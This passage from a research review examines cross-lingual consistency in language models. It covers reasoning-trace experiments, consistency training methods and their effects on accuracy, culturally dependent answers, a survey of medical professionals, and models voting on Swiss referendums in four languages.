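| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 32B | 12% | 43% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 8B | 52% | 48% | 33% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 70B | 24% | 26% | 53% | 56% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7% | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 7% | 4% | 3% |

The smaller DeepSeek models copied the false number about as often in English as in German. The larger ones copied it much less often in English, but still more than half the time in Swahili and Thai. They may detect errors better in English, or they may have memorized the answers, since the problems come from a well-known English test. Either way, a model can give the same correct answer in two languages but rely on its written reasoning much more in one than in the other.

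The Qwen3 models almost never copied the false number. The researchers think this may be because the models saw the test problems in training. But removing the last third of the trace cut Qwen3 14B's accuracy in English by 75 points, and the drop should have been much smaller if the model had memorised the answers. Perhaps its traces state the result several times in the last third, so that one false number at the end has little effect but the cut removes every mention of the result.

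Swapping unfinished traces would be a better test of whether reasoning carries over between languages. A model could be given a problem in Swahili and the first half of its solution in English, cut off before the result, and have to finish the solution in Swahili. It couldn't succeed by copying. If it was more accurate than when given the first half of an unrelated solution, that would show that it can use reasoning from one language to continue in another.

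## Training models to agree across languages, and when answers should differ

Several groups now train models to give the same answers in different languages. This raises consistency scores, often by 10 points or more. An ordinary model may give consistent answers because it uses the same fact in both languages, but a model trained for agreement may have learned to match its answers without sharing any more facts than before.

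### Direct consistency optimization

Liu and colleagues define consistency by comparing two ways of answering a question. A model can answer a Swahili question directly, or it can answer an English translation and have its answer translated back into Swahili. The model is consistent on that question if both ways give each answer about the same probability. One set of probabilities may be more spread out than the other, so a model that is more confident in English can still count as consistent.

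Their training method, direct consistency optimization, pulls the model towards a combination of the two sets of probabilities. If ρ(y | x) is the original model's probability of answer y to question x, and r(y | x) is the probability from the round trip, the target is

target(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · r(y | x)^β / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β sets how much the other language counts. On a parallel benchmark the translations already exist, so for a Swahili question r is just the probability of the same option in English.

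Suppose a model gives these probabilities when asked which organ produces insulin, and β is 1 for both languages:

| Option | English | Swahili | Product | Target for both languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreas | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.71 |
| Liver | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| Spleen | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.07 |
| Kidney | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The Swahili answer changes from liver to pancreas, while the English probabilities hardly move, because the model was more confident in English. If the model had instead given the pancreas 40%, the liver 30%, the spleen 20% and the kidney 10% in English, and the liver 70% and the others 10% each in Swahili, the target would give the liver 75%. The model would then become consistent, but its English answer would change from correct to wrong.

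The training loss measures the distance from the target:

loss = Σ | z(y | x) − log ρ(y | x) − β · log r(y | x) |,

where z(y | x) is the logit that the model in training gives to answer y, and the sum runs over the answers. Nothing in the formula refers to the correct answer. Both ρ and r come from the original model, so the targets stay fixed, and the model doesn't have to write new answers at every step as it would in many kinds of reinforcement learning.

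With β at 1, the target is a plain product, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a weighted geometric mean. A product gives more extreme probabilities than a mean, so if both languages give one option 60% and another 40%, the target is 69% and 31%. Training therefore makes the model more confident wherever its languages already agree, even if they agree on a mistake.

### Results on MMMLU

Liu and colleagues trained five models on MMMLU in 12 languages at once. They left out Swahili and Yoruba, in which most of the models were close to guessing, and Bengali, whose long inputs didn't fit in memory. Each cell gives the original score and the change:

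| Model | RankC | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.6% (+10.6) | 72.5% (+4.0) | 58.1% (+9.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% (+9.4) | 57.3% (+7.5) | 45.8% (+7.6) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% (+6.5) | 70.1% (+0.9) | 62.3% (+2.5) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72.2% (+5.3) | 59.8% (+0.5) | 52.9% (+0.5) |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.1% (+2.7) | 76.6% (+0.4) | 67.3% (+1.3) |

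Consistency rose in every model, and accuracy rose at least slightly. Aya's accuracy barely changed, so most of its gain in RankC must come from giving the same wrong answers across languages or from ranking the rejected options in a more similar order. Training on the correct answers, without a consistency goal, raised Gemma's RankC by the same 6.5 points.

The researchers attribute the gains in accuracy to the model being more confident when it is right. They measure confidence by entropy, which is how spread out a set of probabilities is. For four options it runs from 0 to about 1.39, and lower values mean more confidence. Qwen2.5 14B averaged 0.41 on the questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. Multiplying the probabilities across languages therefore gives more weight to the language in which the model is more confident, which is usually the one in which it is right. The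 target itself is right on 77.0% of the questions, more than the original model was in any single language.

Multiplying the probabilities from two separate models, one trained only on English and the other only on Spanish, would also be more accurate than using either model alone, provided each was more confident when it was right. The gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model shared knowledge between the two languages before training.

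Some of it may not involve knowledge at all. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained separate copies of each model on English plus one other language. The accuracies of two Qwen2.5 models suggest that the larger one started with a different problem:

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, original | Qwen2.5 14B, original | Qwen2.5 14B, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 64.0% | 69.9% | 70.7% |
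| Japanese | 59.1% | 63.2% | 67.4% |
| Spanish | 63.4% | 56.8% | 69.8% |
| Italian | 62.7% | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| Portuguese | 61.9% | 56.4% | 69.7% |

The 14B model beat the 7B one in Chinese and Japanese but trailed it by about 6 points in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. These are three of the best-resourced European languages, so the larger model's lower scores there probably came from trouble picking an answer letter, which the training fixed, rather than from less knowledge.

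A test across subjects fits this explanation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 14B on 390 high school microeconomics questions and tested it on other subjects. RankC rose by 10 to 11 points in anatomy, medical genetics and two levels of mathematics, and accuracy in languages other than English rose by 4 to 12 points. Microeconomics questions can't teach a model anatomy, so it must have become better at using what it already knew. The researchers call this knowledge transfer from English, but getting better at picking answer letters would be enough to explain the gains.

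### When one language is much weaker

For Swahili and Yoruba, Liu and colleagues varied the strength β for each language, keeping the product of the two strengths at 1. Anchoring English means setting β to 0.1 for English questions, so that the model's English answers barely change, and to 10 for questions in the other language. In the second insulin example, these settings would keep the pancreas first in English (38% to the liver's 34%) and also put it first in Swahili (72% to 28%).

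| Pair | Strengths | RankC | Change in English accuracy | Change in the other language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Swahili | Equal | 49.4% → 59.2% | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English–Swahili | Swahili anchored | 49.4% → 59.5% | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| English–Swahili | English anchored | 49.4% → 56.6% | about 0 | +4.2 |
| English–Yoruba | Equal | 45.7% → 57.2% | −15.9 | −1.2 |
| English–Yoruba | Yoruba anchored | 45.7% → 55.4% | −20.0 | −1.2 |
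| English–Yoruba | English anchored | 45.7% → 51.7% | +3.0 | +1.4 |

With equal strengths, answers in English and Yoruba became much more consistent with each other, but accuracy fell in both languages. The setting that raised RankC most for this pair lowered English accuracy by 16 points, and only the setting that raised it least improved accuracy in either language. Choosing the settings by RankC alone would have led to a bad choice for both pairs.

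Even in the successful setting for Swahili, training changed the model's answers to 54% of the questions but raised its accuracy by only 4 points. Most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled each other out, with new mistakes offsetting corrections.

### Four methods under the same conditions

In September 2026, Qi and colleagues compared direct consistency optimization with three other approaches, using the same questions and models for all of them. Three of the researchers had also worked on direct consistency optimization. These are the alternatives:

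- INCLINE leaves the weights alone and transforms the hidden states of other languages to resemble English ones while the model runs.
- English-pivot training treats the English answer as correct. If the model answers B in English and C in Korean, it learns to prefer B in Korean.
- CALM does the same with the most common answer across all languages in place of the English one.

The cells below show the change in RankC on MMMLU, followed by the change in accuracy. CALM needs several languages at once, so its row comes from joint training, and the other rows come from pairing English with one language at a time:

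| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Aya Expanse 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct consistency optimization | +8.65, +1.80 | +12.12, −0.41 | +7.33, +0.50 |
| English-pivot training | −7.92, −11.32 | +5.33, −3.80 | +3.46, −2.95 |
| CALM | +2.36, +1.21 | +1.10, −0.34 | +2.18, −0.57 |
| INCLINE | −0.11, −0.04 | +0.06, +0.05 | −0.04, 0.00 |

Direct consistency optimization and CALM both raised RankC for every model on all three of the study's main benchmarks, but CALM never raised it by more than 2.4 points. On BMLAMA, where the answers are names instead of letters, direct consistency optimization also raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points. On MMMLU, however, it raised Gemma's RankC from 65% to 77% while accuracy slipped from 49.1% to 48.7%. A RankC of 77% on a four-option test means that the first choices match on at least 65% of the questions. The model can be right in both languages on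 at most about 49%, so it now gives the same wrong answer on at least 16%. The trained model gives matching answers more often than the original but shows no sign of additional knowledge in any language, so its RankC alone could mislead a researcher about how much knowledge it shares between languages.

English-pivot training lowered both of Qwen's scores on MMMLU, which is surprising because Qwen is most accurate in English. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions in English, 55% in Korean, and 48% in both. Only the English answer is right on 22% of questions, and only the Korean answer on 7%, so copying the English answer should help. Qi and colleagues attribute the drop to the answer format. A preference for B over C contains almost no information about the fact in question, unlike a preference for "Microsoft" over "Nintendo", so the model may just learn to favour or avoid certain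 letters. On BMLAMA, the same method raised Qwen's RankC by 18 points and its accuracy by 13. The MMMLU result therefore shows only that this training didn't make Qwen's English knowledge more available in other languages, not that the knowledge was unavailable in them.

CALM trains models to prefer the answer that wins a vote across languages, but that answer is often wrong. On MMMLU, it was correct in only 45% to 53% of the training examples, depending on the model. Adding languages the model handles poorly makes the vote less accurate, because its near-random answers in those languages can change the majority.

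The gains also carried over poorly to tests with a different answer format. Training on BMLAMA, where the answers are names, hardly changed models' results on MMMLU, where the answers are letters. After training on XCSQA, a commonsense test with lettered options, direct consistency optimization raised RankC on MMMLU by 4 to 7 points, roughly half to three quarters of the gain from training on MMMLU itself. If training had connected the two languages' knowledge in general, BMLAMA should have helped at least as much as XCSQA, because MMMLU tests facts more than common sense. The gain from XCSQA seems to have come mainly from models choosing letters more uniformly.

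INCLINE produced an extreme case of this. After Qi and colleagues fitted it on BMLAMA, Aya's RankC on MMMLU rose by 26.5 points, the largest gain in the experiment, because the model had started to pick the same letter nearly every time. Its accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the guessing rate.

### A task where agreement is better evidence

Training for agreement works best when wrong answers rarely match. A math problem has one right number and many possible wrong ones, so if several attempts reach the same number, it is probably correct. On a four-option test, two unrelated mistakes match a third of the time, so agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

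Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, used this for reinforcement learning without any correct answers. They took 1,000 English mathematics problems and had each model translate them into ten languages and solve each version 32 times. The reward for an answer is

reward = log (share of all attempts, in every language, that gave this answer).

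If 240 of the 320 attempts at a problem give the answer 42, each of those 240 gets a reward of log 0.75, or −0.29. An answer given by only 8 attempts gets log 0.025, or −3.69. On MGSM, average accuracy rose from 33% to 41% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 44% to 59% for the 7B model and from 55% to 77% for the 14B model.

Some of this improvement may not come from comparing languages. The 14B model originally solved 44% of the problems in Russian, less than the 1.5B model's 46.5%, so weak mathematics or weak Russian can't fully explain its score. After training, it solved 88%. Fine-tuning on English reasoning examples alone, a baseline in the study, brought the 14B model to 76%, almost as high as the new method. Elhady and colleagues point out that the baseline model produces about three times as much text and does part of its reasoning in English, whereas their method improves reasoning in the language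 of the question.

### Questions whose answers depend on the place

All these methods assume that a question has the same answer in every language. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives emergency numbers as an exception, since someone who asks for one in Korean probably doesn't want 911.

Han and colleagues tested how alignment affects answers to such questions using BLEnD, a benchmark about everyday life in different countries. One question asks for a common school cafeteria food, and the expected answers for South Korea are kimchi and rice. They removed the country names from the questions, so the language was the model's only clue to the country. They plotted the change in accuracy on BLEnD against the change on Global MMLU for four ways of aligning Gemma 3 12B with English, including the steering vectors of Lim and colleagues.

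All four methods raised the average on Global MMLU, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and all four lowered it on BLEnD. One method, which trains the model to answer in the language of the question, gained 1.9 points on Global MMLU and lost 3.4 on BLEnD. Han and colleagues call such losses cultural erasure. They found that steering worked best in the middle layers for general knowledge and in deeper layers for cultural knowledge. Steering the two kinds of knowledge separately reduced the conflict between them but did not remove it.

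Qi and colleagues found less damage. They took models trained on BMLAMA, MMMLU or XCSQA and tested them on GeoMLAMA, whose questions include when people usually shower (in China, in the evening). On the questions whose right answers differ between English and Chinese, Qwen's RankC between the two languages rose by 4.8 points after direct consistency optimization on BMLAMA, while accuracy in each language changed by half a point or less.

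This is only mildly reassuring. When the right answers differ, any matching first choice is wrong in at least one language, so greater agreement is not an improvement. Accuracy may have held steady partly because there was little accuracy to lose. Qwen started at 36% in English and 56% in Chinese for the English–Chinese pair, and at 22% in English and 16% in Persian for the English–Persian pair. With 100 questions for one pair and 60 for the other, a loss of a few points would also be easy to miss.

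The results on BLEnD with free-form answers depended on the model. Qwen and Aya lost at most about half a point in languages other than English, and Qwen sometimes gained. All three kinds of training made Gemma 3 4B less accurate, by up to 4.3 points. Some models may be more prone to this loss than others, and Han and colleagues also used a Gemma model, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to.

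Both studies treat the language as a stand-in for the country. Han and colleagues count Spain's answer as the right one in Spanish, although a Spanish speaker in Mexico may need a different answer. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* covers the case where the model has information about who is asking. If a British user asks about literature, a model may name Shakespeare when the question is in English and Cervantes when it is in Spanish. Here the answer should stay the same, because the user is the same person.

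The study trained three models to prefer the most common answer across eight languages. Agreement corrected for chance (κ_S) rose by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the model. But more consistent answers don't necessarily fit the user better. Llama's answers fitted the user's stated nationality 49.9% of the time before the training and 43.1% after. A softer version of the training reversed most of this drop.

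### Two positions in medicine

Researchers disagree about whether a model's answers to medical questions should vary with the language of the question. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) review the arguments for each side in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*.

Supporters of consistency hold that whether a medical answer is correct depends on scientific evidence, which doesn't change with the language of the question. A drug works the same way in a patient who speaks Hindi as in one who speaks English. If a model gives the Hindi speaker a different answer, that answer is probably worse, because models are trained on less health information in Hindi, and it is often of lower quality. On this view, tolerating differences means accepting worse care for people who don't speak English. Most multilingual medical benchmarks are based on this position,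 since they are translated exams that keep the original answers.

Supporters of adaptation reply that medical advice depends on national guidelines, the treatments available and how people understand illness, as well as on biology. Guidelines for osteoporosis, for example, draw on the same international research but differ between countries. The American guideline estimates the risk of a fracture from bone density and a tool with about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables besides bone density, age and gender. Good advice in one country can therefore lose marks on a benchmark based on another country's practice. In a study of a health chatbot for women in India, dietary advice lost marks on an American-designed benchmark because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

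Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States (170 in medicine, 121 in language technology and 57 in anthropology) to choose between two positions. The first was that language should not influence the answer, which should follow current scientific knowledge. The second was that answers should reflect the medical approaches of the culture in question, because language is tied to cultural identity and to different ideas of illness and healing.

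In each country, at least 75% of anthropologists preferred adaptation. Medical and language technology professionals were divided. Among medical professionals, 65% chose consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. The German figure is the only one of the six results for these two professions that differs significantly from an even split.

The researchers also asked 11 language models to answer as members of these professions. When answering as medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84% of the time, compared with an average of 54% among real medical professionals. The models also failed to reproduce the difference between Germany and the United States. A developer who used these simulated opinions to decide how a medical model should behave would overestimate the support for consistency.

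The forced choice may exaggerate the disagreement among the human respondents. A doctor could want the same account of how a drug works in every language but different screening advice in different countries. The question also ties adaptation to language, although a Spanish speaker may live in Madrid, rural Oaxaca or Buenos Aires. Someone could oppose adapting answers to the language and still want the model to follow the guidelines of the patient's country. Stating the country in benchmark questions would resolve much of this ambiguity. "I live in Germany. When should I be screened for bowel cancer?" should get the same recommendation in German, Turkish and English, even if the explanation differs in style.

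### Swiss ballots in four languages

Political questions have no correct answer to agree on, but Swiss referendums at least keep the country fixed. The government publishes a booklet on each proposal in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so the translations are official and all four concern the same law. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models the summaries of 48 federal proposals from 2021 to 2026 and told them to vote yes or no:

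| Model | Same vote in all languages | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
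| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Qwen and Grok have the same consistency score, but Grok's votes would match more often by chance because it votes no on almost everything. If each model's votes in the four languages were unrelated, all four would match on about 12% of the proposals for Qwen and about 61% for Grok. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, Qwen's consistency is 0.81 and Grok's is 0.57.

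Mistral's votes changed the most, from 17% yes in German to 82% in Romansh. The Romansh figure is based on only about 28 votes, because the model refused 42% of those questions. Barmettler left refusals out of the comparison, so some proposals count as consistent based on three languages. Counting refusals as different answers, as κ_S does with invalid answers, would lower Mistral's score further.

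German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss vote differently on subjects such as welfare and European integration, but the models' differences between the two languages didn't follow those of the voters. If they had, a supporter of adaptation might have defended some of them. The test would have detected a moderate correlation of 0.3 only about half the time, so it can't exclude a weak link. Still, there is no sign that Mistral's answers in Romansh reflected the views of Romansh speakers. A bilingual citizen who asked Mistral about the same proposal in both languages could get opposite advice, for no reason that either side of the medical debate would accept.

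High consistency is hard to interpret here because a model that repeats a memorized result will vote the same way in every language. GPT-5.4's German votes matched the actual result on 97.9% of the proposals, and its training data may have included many of those results. Barmettler compared proposals from before and after the models' release and found no significant drop in agreement with the voters, but there were few later proposals for the models with known dates. Asking about referendums that haven't taken place yet would rule out this kind of memory.
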